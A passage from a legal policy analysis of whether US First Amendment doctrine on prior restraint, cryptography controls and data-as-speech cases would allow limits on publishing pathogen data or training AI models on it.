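This weakens the case for forbidding developers to train on public data. Suppose a law required the developers of an open-weight protein model to exclude every public viral sequence. Vaccine researchers who used the model as released would get worse predictions. A skilled person with bad intentions could download the same sequences and restore the missing capability for less than the price of a textbook. The law might still stop people who lack that skill, and it would do more for models whose weights stay on the developer's servers.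 But those developers can also monitor users and block answers, so they have less need to withhold data.

The same results support controlling access to new data. Maiwald and colleagues call them encouraging for limits on access, because their models needed data from a viral family to perform well on it and did not readily generalize from other families.

But if the withheld data leaked or were published abroad even once, restoring the capability could again take no more work than fine-tuning.

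## May the US government forbid the publication of scientific information?

Keeping pathogen data scarce means stopping laboratories from publishing some of it. A government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication is a prior restraint, and American judges accept prior restraints more reluctantly than almost any other limit on speech. Unlike punishment after publication, a prior restraint keeps the material from the public, so few people outside the government can judge whether stopping it was right.

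### Troop ships and the Pentagon Papers

The modern doctrine dates from 1931, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Near v. Minnesota* against a state law that let judges shut down newspapers they found scandalous or defamatory. A judge could suppress a paper that accused officials of misconduct unless the publisher showed that the charges were true and printed with good motives. Printing the paper again would then be contempt of court. The justices called this the essence of censorship, though they left people free to sue for libel afterwards. They also allowed a few exceptions. In wartime, for example, a government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships.

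Forty years later the government tried to use national security as an exception. In June 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) refused, by six votes to three. Its joint opinion was a few paragraphs long and held only that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification. All nine justices also wrote separately, so lawyers have had to piece together the reasoning from their opinions.

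Hugo Black and William Douglas thought that no court could ever stop a newspaper from printing the news. William Brennan would have allowed it only if the government proved that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a ship already at sea. He suggested that even in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear holocaust might qualify, but said the government could not rely on claims that publication "could" or "might" do harm. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

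Stewart's phrase has become the usual test, even though only two justices signed his opinion. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* reports that at least five justices accepted that some prior restraints would be constitutional, but that no cohesive doctrine has emerged.

White's own opinion suggests that a narrow statute could help the government, because he rejected the injunction "at least in the absence of" clear and suitably limited authorization from Congress. He also said he would readily uphold criminal convictions on facts that could not justify an injunction, so Congress may be able to punish a publication even if a court could not have stopped it. But a statute alone is not enough to justify an injunction, since Minnesota had one in *Near*.

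### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government tried again to block publication, this time relying on a statute. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and read public documents to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish the result as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It".

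According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine sent the manuscript to the Energy Department in late February and asked officials to check its accuracy. They decided that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could be published. The magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act on March 8.

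The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government disputed this, but also argued that it did not matter whether individual facts were public. It said the danger came from explaining concepts that nobody had previously disclosed "in conjunction with one another". Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that this theory was unusual because the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information, or even that any official had classified it.

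The physicist Hans Bethe gave evidence for the government. He swore that the manuscript described the essential design of hydrogen bombs, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programs knew it. (Theodore Postol, an expert for the magazine, had used one of Bethe's own published articles as a source.)

In his March 26 ruling, Judge Robert Warren found that some of the article's key concepts were not public and that assembling the public facts had taken skill. He gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine, which few readers could have done. This reasoning is weaker now because people can use AI models to find and combine scattered facts, so the expertise that Warren thought scarce is much easier to get.

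Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, though he did not consider it a recipe. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, because a country would need a large industry and many talented scientists. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had made a basic mistake about chain reactions that nobody noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

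He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers on three grounds. Those documents described past events, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and Congress had passed no law that clearly covered them. He also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He compared the article to information about troop movements in wartime and issued a preliminary injunction against its technical parts. To his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

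Warren had first offered the two sides mediation before a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, but they did not agree to it. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested an out-of-court settlement, partly because it expected similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, which it thought might someday reveal "means of destruction that ought not be published".

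### How the injunction ended

The government's position weakened over the following months. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, reports that the government acknowledged it had "mistakenly" declassified scores of documents at least as secret as Morland's article and put them on public library shelves. Chuck Hansen, an amateur who studied nuclear weapons, then discussed how the bomb worked in a letter to Senator Charles Percy about the case. The government obtained an order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter.

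In September another newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed the whole letter. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. On October 1, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued a one-word opinion, "dismissed", in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine published Morland's article in November, according to Parker's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (2009). The courts had delayed it by about half a year.

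Parker says Warren's opinion still provides precedent, but it has little authority. It comes from a single trial judge and does not bind other courts. Warren was also deciding only whether to stop publication until a trial, so the government just had to show a reasonable likelihood of winning. No appeals court has ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

Warren's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the test he said he was applying. He wrote repeatedly that the article "could" help another country, which is the kind of claim Brennan had rejected. He found "direct, immediate and irreparable damage" only by treating a faster foreign weapons program as damage in itself, even though a country that used the article might still have been years from its first bomb.

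Officials were more cautious in at least one later case. In 2015 the Energy Department asked the physicist Ford to make extensive changes to his history of the hydrogen bomb but did not try to force him. After *The New York Times* reported the dispute, the book reached first place in Amazon's physics category, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). A failed public attempt to censor a work may therefore bring it more readers than leaving it alone would.

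### Cryptography without an Atomic Energy Act

Cryptography was the other science that worried American officials in the late 1970s. Intelligence agencies feared that academic research on codes would help foreign governments protect their messages. Bobby Inman, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told *Science* in 1978 that he would like powers like those the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear information. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes what the NSA did without such powers.

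The National Security Agency used patent secrecy orders, among other means, to restrict cryptography. One order covered a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist, until officials realized that the material had already been published. Another covered a voice scrambler by four private inventors. The agency's reviewers disagreed about the scrambler, so its director, Bobby Inman, imposed the order because he thought uncertain cases should be decided in favor of national security. An official responsible for preventing harm has a strong incentive to decide this way, which helps explain why courts put the burden of proof on the government. The House Committee on Government Operations noted that no court had ever tested the Invention Secrecy Act against the First Amendment.

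Export law looked more powerful because the arms-export rules required a license to send cryptographic information abroad or disclose it to foreigners, which could include presenting a paper at a conference. But in May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told President Carter's science adviser that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to private researchers. According to the summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the main reason was that the rules lacked meaningful safeguards for applicants.

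The office was still worried in 1981, after the State Department had drafted new rules, and advised the department to narrow them instead of waiting for a court to do so. In another opinion, summarized by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the office concluded that export licensing of technical information would probably survive a court challenge only if it was limited to exports likely to cause grave harm under the Pentagon Papers test. A law that punished people after they had shared the information could cover much more. These opinions carry some weight, though they are not court rulings, because the government's own lawyers were telling it that it had less power than it wanted.

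The agency and the researchers eventually settled on voluntary review of manuscripts, which the Corson panel thought would be hard to copy in other fields. According to Vanzant's *Dangerous Minds*, the National Academies declined to copy it for biology in 2004, partly because biologists publish many more papers. Vanzant also considers voluntary review too weak, because a scientist who disagrees with the reviewers can post the paper online, which he calls the "publisher's veto."

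He considers a law for biology based on the Invention Secrecy Act, under which an agency could delay a dangerous paper for up to a year. He acknowledges that the comparison has a serious flaw, since an inventor accepts the secrecy rules in return for a chance at a patent, while a biologist who submits a paper to the agency gets nothing. The time limit would make the restraint easier to defend in court but much less useful, because a government would often still be working on a countermeasure when the data came out.

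### Bernstein, Junger and the end of the controls

The courts considered the licensing rules in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export license to publish either. He sued, and the trial court held that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech.

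In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court agreed that the rules were a prior restraint. By then the Commerce Department ran the licensing system, and LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* lists that system's main faults. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had no firm deadline for a final decision, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. Mark and Scher emphasize that the ruling was narrow. It protected source code that researchers used to communicate with each other, but not object code, the version that a machine runs.

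The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit also held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. The State Department had made a similar argument about a disk of encryption software, saying it controlled the disk because the software could encrypt messages, not because of any information on it.

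The Commerce Department gave up most of these controls voluntarily. From January 2000, people could post encryption source code online without a license if they notified the government. In 2021 the department dropped the notice requirement for code that uses standard methods. No higher court decided whether the old rules were constitutional, so a future government could try similar rules for biological data and argue that the question is still open.

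Such rules would need to avoid the faults in the encryption system. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect of a licensing scheme: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. The Pathogen Data Board that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would have deadlines and an appeals body, but its test of what scientists "reasonably anticipated" is not a clear standard.

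Even perfect procedural safeguards might not be enough to justify a ban on publication. The main case on these safeguards, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), concerned film censorship. In the Pentagon Papers case, Brennan warned that *Freedman* did not apply because it rested on the idea that obscenity is not protected speech, while the Vietnam documents were fully protected. A scientist's measurements are probably closer to the Vietnam documents, so the government would still have to prove serious harm even if it treated applicants fairly.

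### Promises, classification and criminal intent

The government has a much stronger legal case against people who have promised to keep a secret. In 1980 the Supreme Court let it take Frank Snepp's profits from a book about Vietnam. Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published the book without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, but Snepp still lost because he had broken his agreement.

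Controlled access could use the same principle. A researcher who wanted to work with restricted virus data held by the government could sign an agreement not to publish the raw data or export a model trained on it. The agreement would bind only people who signed it, so it would not restrict a company that produced similar data with its own money.

Classification is also fairly secure legally when the government owns the research. In *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, a paper on the H5N1 dispute, Kraemer and Gostin call properly classified research the clearest case in which the government may restrict publication. They are less sure about "controlled unclassified information", a label agencies put on sensitive material that does not qualify for classification. They would ask whether such material poses a genuine security risk and whether a less restrictive measure would work.

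Criminal law can reach private people who have signed no agreement. 18 U.S.C. 842(p) makes it a federal crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to teach others to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction. The law probably survives a First Amendment challenge because its intent requirement makes the teacher a participant in the crime, like someone who draws a floor plan for a burglar.

The same requirement makes the offense nearly useless against open publication. Congress could weaken it to "reason to believe" that someone will misuse the data, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear information. But almost any virologist could foresee some misuse, so the weaker version would threaten ordinary science and be much easier to challenge.

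### Advice to terrorist groups

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a ban on giving training or expert advice to foreign groups that the government had designated as terrorist organizations. The court did not require proof of a violent purpose. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach two such groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, how to use international law and resolve conflicts peacefully. The court accepted the government's argument that even peaceful help can free up a group's resources for violence.

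Mark and Scher find this encouraging for AI regulation, because the government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. They argue that an unlicensed open-weight model with dangerous abilities would similarly give dangerous people resources they lack. They think AI help with biological weapons fits *Holder* better than more speculative dangers do, such as loss of control over AI.

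*Holder* is still not a very close match for a law against publishing scientific information. The ban in that case covered only help given to, or coordinated with, a designated group. The court said it was not suggesting that the government could restrict independent speech, even speech that benefited terrorists. A laboratory that posts data publicly, or a developer that releases a model to everyone, is not working with such a group. *Holder* would support a law against training a terrorist organization to use a biological model, but offers little support for a ban on publishing the data used to build the model.

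### Money with conditions

The H5N1 dispute raised a different question, because the government had paid for the experiments. Kraemer and Gostin think the advisory board's request to cut material from the papers was constitutional, since the journals were free to refuse. Forcing journals to comply with such a request would usually be an unconstitutional prior restraint. Kraemer and Gostin call the validity of grant conditions that require prepublication review of unclassified research "unclear but also arguably unconstitutional".

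Supporters of such conditions argue that nobody has a right to a grant, and that a scientist who dislikes the terms can look for money elsewhere. But the government could use the same reasoning to restrict publication on almost any subject, since federal grants support so much of American science. In 1991 a federal district court in Washington sided with Stanford University against a clause that required researchers to get approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) before publishing preliminary findings on an artificial heart. Like Warren's opinion, this ruling does not bind other courts.

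The government can avoid most of the problem by refusing to pay for an experiment. The July 2026 research policy works mainly this way, and if an experiment never takes place, there are no results to restrict. But a refusal to fund can also look like pressure. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told the computer scientist Leonard Adleman that it would not pay for part of his cryptography research. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the NSA had asked to fund that part itself. Adleman feared that the NSA would later classify his work and cut off the money if he objected.

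The stopgap that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, in which NIH would write the first data rules, is therefore legally uncertain. The legally safest rule would only require grantees to put the most hazardous data in a secure repository open to any qualified scientist, and would leave them free to publish their conclusions. A rule that let officials read and reject manuscripts would be much closer to the Stanford clause.

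### Can a slow, probable harm be "direct, immediate, and irreparable"?

A born-secret law for pathogen data would cover private laboratories that had made no promises, taken no grants and had no criminal intent. The government therefore could not rely on any of these to justify the law, which would have to meet the test for prior restraints. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion about their own proposal to classify AI research, which they call a "classic prior restraint". They think it would survive only where the government had hard evidence. In the nuclear case, the government could cite the destruction the bomb had already caused. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, however large.

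Pathogen data fall between the two. A pandemic can certainly kill millions of people, but it is much less certain that a particular dataset would cause one.

| Publication | What must happen before anyone is hurt | How soon it could happen | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing date of a troop ship in wartime | An enemy attacks the ship | Days | No |
| Hydrogen bomb article | A government builds a weapons industry and then uses or threatens to use the bomb | Years | No |
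| New data on a dangerous virus | Someone trains a model, makes a virus from its output and releases it | Probably months or years | No |

The government could easily show that the harm would be irreparable, since nobody can bring back the victims of a pandemic.

Whether the harm is immediate depends on what counts as harm. Warren counted a faster weapons program as damage in itself. By analogy, virus data would do damage when somebody trained a dangerous model on them, which might be within weeks. If only an attack counts as harm, the government would have to describe events that might be years away. Warren's reading fits technologies that nobody can withdraw after release, but it has no obvious limit, because much ordinary science helps some hostile country or person do something faster.

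It is harder to show that the harm would be direct. An enemy navy that learns a ship's sailing date already has the motive and the means to sink the ship. A virus dataset would reach thousands of scientists who want to cure disease and perhaps one person who wants to cause it, and that person would still need a laboratory.

The word "surely" is probably the biggest obstacle, because the case for restricting the data rests on a small chance of an enormous loss. Courts have sometimes allowed for such reasoning. In a 1976 case about press coverage of a criminal trial, the Supreme Court used a formula from Judge Learned Hand that weighs a harm's gravity, discounted by its improbability, against the restriction needed to avoid it. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China notes that the justices nevertheless unanimously overturned the order against the press. Applied to a pandemic, the formula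 could justify a restraint even if the chance of disaster were well below one percent.

The formula could also justify far too much. If an official imagines a large enough disaster, almost any probability is enough to justify a ban, and nobody can check an estimate of one in ten thousand against experience. A judge applying the formula should therefore ask how much the particular dataset adds to the risk. The protein-model experiments suggest that the answer varies greatly between virus families. The government would have a much stronger case if it had trained models with and without the disputed data, and found a specific dangerous ability only in the models trained with it, than if it relied on a general list of viruses.

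Even then, the government would have to get to court in time. It could stop *The Progressive* only because the magazine had mailed the government the manuscript and announced a publication date. A laboratory can upload a dataset without telling anyone. The law would have to make every virologist ask permission before posting data to catch the few dangerous datasets, and most of the researchers it silenced while they waited would have harmless data.

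## Would a limit on training data survive a First Amendment challenge?

A rule about training could avoid much of the legal trouble with publication bans, because virologists could still publish their measurements and anyone could still read them. The rule would restrict only AI developers, who could not train models on the data. No court appears to have ruled on such a law, so lawyers argue by analogy from cases about drug marketing, social media and computer code.

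### Why training might count as speech

The most useful precedent on data is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont pharmacies sold records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Vermont restricted the sale and use of these records for marketing without the doctor's consent. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3, saying that creating and sharing information is speech. Barthold quotes the Court's statement that facts are "the beginning point for much of the speech" that advances human knowledge.

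A table of virus measurements is information in this sense. A ban on training with it would also resemble Vermont's law, which denied marketers records that researchers could use, because everyone except AI developers could still use the measurements.

But Vermont wanted to make drug companies less persuasive, which is close to the core of what the First Amendment forbids. A government that restricts training data because it fears a biological model could design viruses is not trying to make anyone less persuasive. The Court also declined to decide whether some kinds of information fall outside its general rule, and it said that a law allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances would have been quite a different case. That remark suggests that a law controlling everyone's access to the data would be easier to defend than one that left the data public and restricted only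 AI developers.

Barthold also relies on the public's right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has upheld in cases beyond those about foreign propaganda. In 1959 it overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller who had stocked an obscene book. The Court reasoned that if booksellers were liable for every book on their shelves, they would stock fewer, and their burden would become "the public's burden". In 1969 it held that Georgia could not punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, though Barthold acknowledges that the decision rested partly on privacy. On this view, a government that restricts an AI developer also restricts everyone who reads the model's answers.

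The argument is harder to apply to training, because anyone who wants the published measurements can still get them from the journal. The greatest loss to readers would be the unpublished predictions a model could make from those measurements, which are also what the government would be worried about.

A third argument comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies could remove or demote posts. A majority of the justices said that a company compiling other people's posts into a feed makes expressive choices, much as an editor does. Barthold reads this as protecting a developer's choice of training data, since a model tends to repeat the views in that data. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Paradis agrees and gives the example of two models,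 one trained only on Fox News transcripts and the other only on MSNBC's, whose answers would differ starkly. Paradis also points out that copyright law protects an editor's selection of material even when others wrote all of it.

This reading of *Moody* has two weaknesses. Barthold concedes that the passage was not strictly necessary to the ruling, because the Court sent both cases back on another ground, although the Court clearly meant it to guide the lower courts. The analogy also fits news transcripts much better than viral genomes, which express no opinion. Paradis leaves protein models out of the argument and assumes that they get whatever protection scientific data get. The editorial argument therefore adds little to *Sorrell* for the models that most worry biosecurity researchers.

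### Training as scientific inquiry

*Science as Speech* (Ram, 2017) offers a theory that fits biological models better. Ram, a law professor, starts from the 1968 case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in protest. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and set out a test for laws that regulate conduct but also burden speech. Such a law must be within the government's power, further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and burden expression no more than necessary.

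Experiments produce the knowledge that people later discuss, even though they do not usually express anything themselves. Ram would therefore change the third condition to require that the government's interest be unrelated to suppressing the production of knowledge. A rule that virologists must work in a secure laboratory would pass, because it prevents infections whatever the experiment finds. A ban on the experiment for fear that someone might misuse the results would fail, because its purpose is to stop people from finding something out. Ram thinks such a ban would probably fail the fourth condition too, since laboratories abroad can often do the same work, as one did with H5N1.

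A university team that trains a protein model to learn how mutations change a virus seems to be doing research in this sense. A law meant to keep the model from learning this would fail Ram's test. A company training a general chatbot has a weaker claim, because Ram limits "science" to work that aims to add to shared knowledge.

Ram allows two exceptions. The government could stop research if it could lawfully stop scientists from publishing the result. It might also be able to ban the pursuit of knowledge that has only harmful uses, but pathogen data rarely qualify because they also help people design vaccines. Ram's test is a scholarly proposal that no court appears to have adopted.

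### Why training might count as conduct

In 1965 a man who wanted to visit Cuba argued that a travel ban violated his right to inform himself. The Supreme Court rejected this, saying that almost any restriction on action could be "clothed by ingenious argument in the garb of decreased data flow". The government could likewise argue that a limit on training data restricts an action, since no person has to read the data while the program runs.

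Mark and Scher distinguish between the code that trains a model and the weights that result. They compare a model to a skyscraper. The plans carry ideas between architects and builders, but the First Amendment does not protect the elevator shafts and fire exits. Engineers write training code, discuss it and teach it in graduate courses, so it is probably speech. The weights are instructions to a machine, and nobody discusses the individual numbers, so Mark and Scher liken them to object code, which the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion did not protect. If they are right, a rule about what goes into the weights is more like a building code than a restriction on speech.

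Paradis replies that unreadability proves little, because nobody can read the marks on a CD either, and they still carry speech. In an essay that Paradis quotes, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue that no human writes a model's weights or has much influence over what they might communicate. (Bloomfield and Rozenshtein also advocate controls on pathogen data, so they have a stake in the answer.)

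The CD comparison is reasonable for a language model that paraphrases what people wrote, but weaker for a biological model. A protein model is useful because it returns a sequence or a score that nobody composed, whereas a CD plays back what someone recorded.

The University of Houston's Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, extends the argument to a model's answers. Salib reasons that developers want a model that can produce almost any answer, and they cannot predict its answers, so those answers are no more the developers' speech than a child's words are the parents' speech. The model itself has no constitutional rights. But Salib accepts that people have an interest in receiving a model's answers and use models to produce their own speech. The First Amendment would therefore protect a model roughly as it protects a theater or a radio frequency, under tests that are easier for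 the government to pass.

Salib's article is about models' answers, but it also bears on training data. If developers do not speak through their models, choosing a corpus looks more like designing a tool than editing a newspaper. Barthold disagrees, citing a 1995 case about a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston. The organizers let almost anyone march and did not edit the marchers' messages, yet the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected their parade.

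Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison go further than Salib in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025). They argue that a model's output is not speech because no one intends it, so users have little or no right to receive it. They know of no binding American case that protects something made without significant, intentional human involvement, and they cite a 1983 appeals court that doubted whether a talking cat had free-speech rights. Their position seems too strong, because Americans had a right to read foreign propaganda in the 1965 mail case even though the foreign propagandists had no First Amendment rights. Salib's intermediate position is easier to reconcile with that decision.

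### What judges have said about AI so far

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Barthold reports that she relied on a concurring opinion in *Moody* in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI decides what to remove. Conway's decision was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the case settled without review by an appeals court.

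The closest case about training data concerns a disclosure law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post general summaries of their training data, including its sources and approximate size. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the result depends heavily on whether the summaries are commercial speech, a category that includes advertising and gets less protection. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal decided that they probably were, because they help customers compare models, and he declined to block the law.

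He applied a form of intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law directly advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary, rather than the mildest test, which courts often use for factual disclosures. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later. Advocates of free expression have disagreed with the company. A brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs more information about how companies build AI systems.

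The appeal could settle whether a state may make developers describe their training data. It could still leave open whether a state may tell them what to exclude, because a company can object to describing its data without claiming that training is speech.

An August 2026 ruling is less favorable to Barthold's reading of *Moody*. A federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law that restricts personalized social media feeds. Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law* reports that the companies failed to show a First Amendment violation. Techdirt's critical article *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) interprets the decision as protecting a company's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it. If other judges reasoned this way about AI, a developer's decision to filter viral genomes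 out of training data might get more protection than a decision to include them.

xAI sued in 2026 to challenge Minnesota's ban on tools that undress people in photographs, according to Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* page. In another case, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Both suits are about what AI systems produce, so they may not resolve the status of training data.

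### Strict or intermediate scrutiny?

If training gets some First Amendment protection, the result will depend mostly on which test a court applies. Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. Intermediate scrutiny is milder, but Atkinson and colleagues explain that the government must still show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural", that the law will reduce it directly and materially, and that people still have ample other ways to communicate.

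Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. A list of forbidden pathogen data is defined by content, which is a serious problem for the government. The government would argue that it objects to what the data enable a model to do, regardless of the ideas they convey. Courts have accepted a similar argument for software. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., used intermediate scrutiny to uphold a ban on breaking digital copyright locks, because the ban targeted what the code did.

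The government can also cite two Supreme Court decisions from 2025. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the justices unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. They assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress's reason for the law, to keep China from collecting data on 170 million American users, was unrelated to content. They also gave weight to the government's judgment about national security but stressed that their holding was narrow.

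The TikTok decision would help a government that wanted to act before a catastrophe, because the Court did not require proof that China had already misused the data. But a list of restricted virus measurements would single out data by subject, which Congress did not do with TikTok's videos. A judge might conclude that the government's reason for the limit cannot be separated from the content.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* partly addresses this difficulty. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of the sites' material was sexual and harmful to minors. The law depended on content, but the Court upheld it six to three under intermediate scrutiny. Minors had no right to see the material, and the majority thought age checks burdened adults only incidentally.

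*Paxton* offers some support for vetting the users of hazardous data, since qualified scientists could still get access after proving who they were. It offers much weaker support for a flat ban. The majority also relied on the fact that some of the audience had no right to the material. Scientific data have no such audience, except perhaps people who intend to build a weapon, so a court might limit the decision to sexual material and children.

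*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* could help either side. The Supreme Court refused to use the milder *O'Brien* test because the banned assistance consisted of communicating advice to people. A developer who trains a model communicates the data only to a machine, so a court could distinguish the case. If the court applied the stricter test instead, the government could still win, as it did in *Holder*.

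Intermediate scrutiny seems more likely for a rule limited to biological models, because the speech claim is weaker and the concern about function is clearer. A rule requiring chatbot makers to leave out particular papers would be much closer to *Moody*, and strict scrutiny would be a real possibility.

### Five rules for one dataset

Suppose again that a laboratory has measured how variants of a dangerous virus behave. Congress could respond in at least five ways. The table gives the likely legal test and result for each, but the last two rows are mostly predictions from analogy.

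| Rule | Likely test | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| A private company may not publish the dataset | The test for prior restraints | Struck down, unless the government proves a specific and grave danger |
| A university that takes a federal grant must keep the funded data in a secure repository | Limits on the conditions attached to federal money | Upheld, if scientists may still publish their conclusions |
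| Only approved users may enter a government repository | Little scrutiny, unless officials choose users by their views | Upheld |
| Developers may not train models on listed data | Intermediate for biological models, possibly strict for language models | Doubtful if the data are public, better if they are not |
| Developers may not release weights with a measured dangerous capability | Intermediate, plus the safeguards required of licensing systems | Upheld for a narrow rule on biological models, uncertain for language models |

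#### A ban on publication

The government's best argument would be that the harm could be large and permanent. The company would answer that measurements are speech under *Sorrell* and that the harm is too uncertain to justify a prior restraint.

Congress could try to avoid the rule against prior restraints by punishing the company afterwards. Courts would probably still apply strict scrutiny, because the crime would depend on the subject of the data. The company would then point to less restrictive measures, such as screening DNA orders, and the government would have to explain why they were not enough.

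#### A condition on a grant

The government would argue that it paid for the measurements and so may decide how grantees handle them. In 2013 the Supreme Court distinguished between conditions that define what a federal program pays for and conditions that use the money to control speech outside the program, and it struck down a rule requiring funded groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A requirement to store the funded dataset securely is the first kind of condition, which is more likely to survive a challenge. Ram also thinks limits on funding for infectious-disease research are probably constitutional.

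The university's best reply would be that scientists must show their data to persuade anyone, so hiding the data also weakens their conclusions. The university would have a stronger case if the condition covered its privately funded work or let officials veto a paper. The 1991 ruling for Stanford would then help, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether the government may require prepublication review of unclassified research that it funds.

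#### Controlled access to a government repository

The public has no general constitutional right to information the government holds. In *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting* (1999), the Supreme Court considered a California law that let journalists and scholars get the addresses of people who had been arrested, but not businesses that wanted to sell those people something. The Court rejected a broad challenge, reasoning that California could have withheld the addresses from everyone. By the same logic, an agency could let vaccine researchers use its virus data and turn away an anonymous AI developer.

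A rejected developer's best argument would be that the agency selects users unfairly. In the 1999 case, four justices said that a state could not release such records only to people who shared the ruling party's politics. A repository that admitted only supporters of the administration's biosecurity policy would have the same fault. A repository that selected users based on their credentials, their security and the purpose of their project should be safe from this argument.

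This result depends on the government having obtained the data lawfully for itself. If a statute forced a private company to deposit its measurements and barred it from sharing them with anyone else, the company could argue that the repository was in effect a publication ban. In *Sorrell* the Court distinguished the California case because Vermont was restricting information already in private hands. That distinction is a problem for the Biosecurity Data Levels, which are meant to bind private laboratories as well as public ones. No court has ruled on such a scheme for scientific data.

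#### A ban on training with listed data

The government would argue that the law silences nobody, because scientists could still publish, readers could still read, and developers could still write about the virus. The law would only bar the use of certain data to build an AI model with a dangerous ability, much as the copyright law restricts what a program does.

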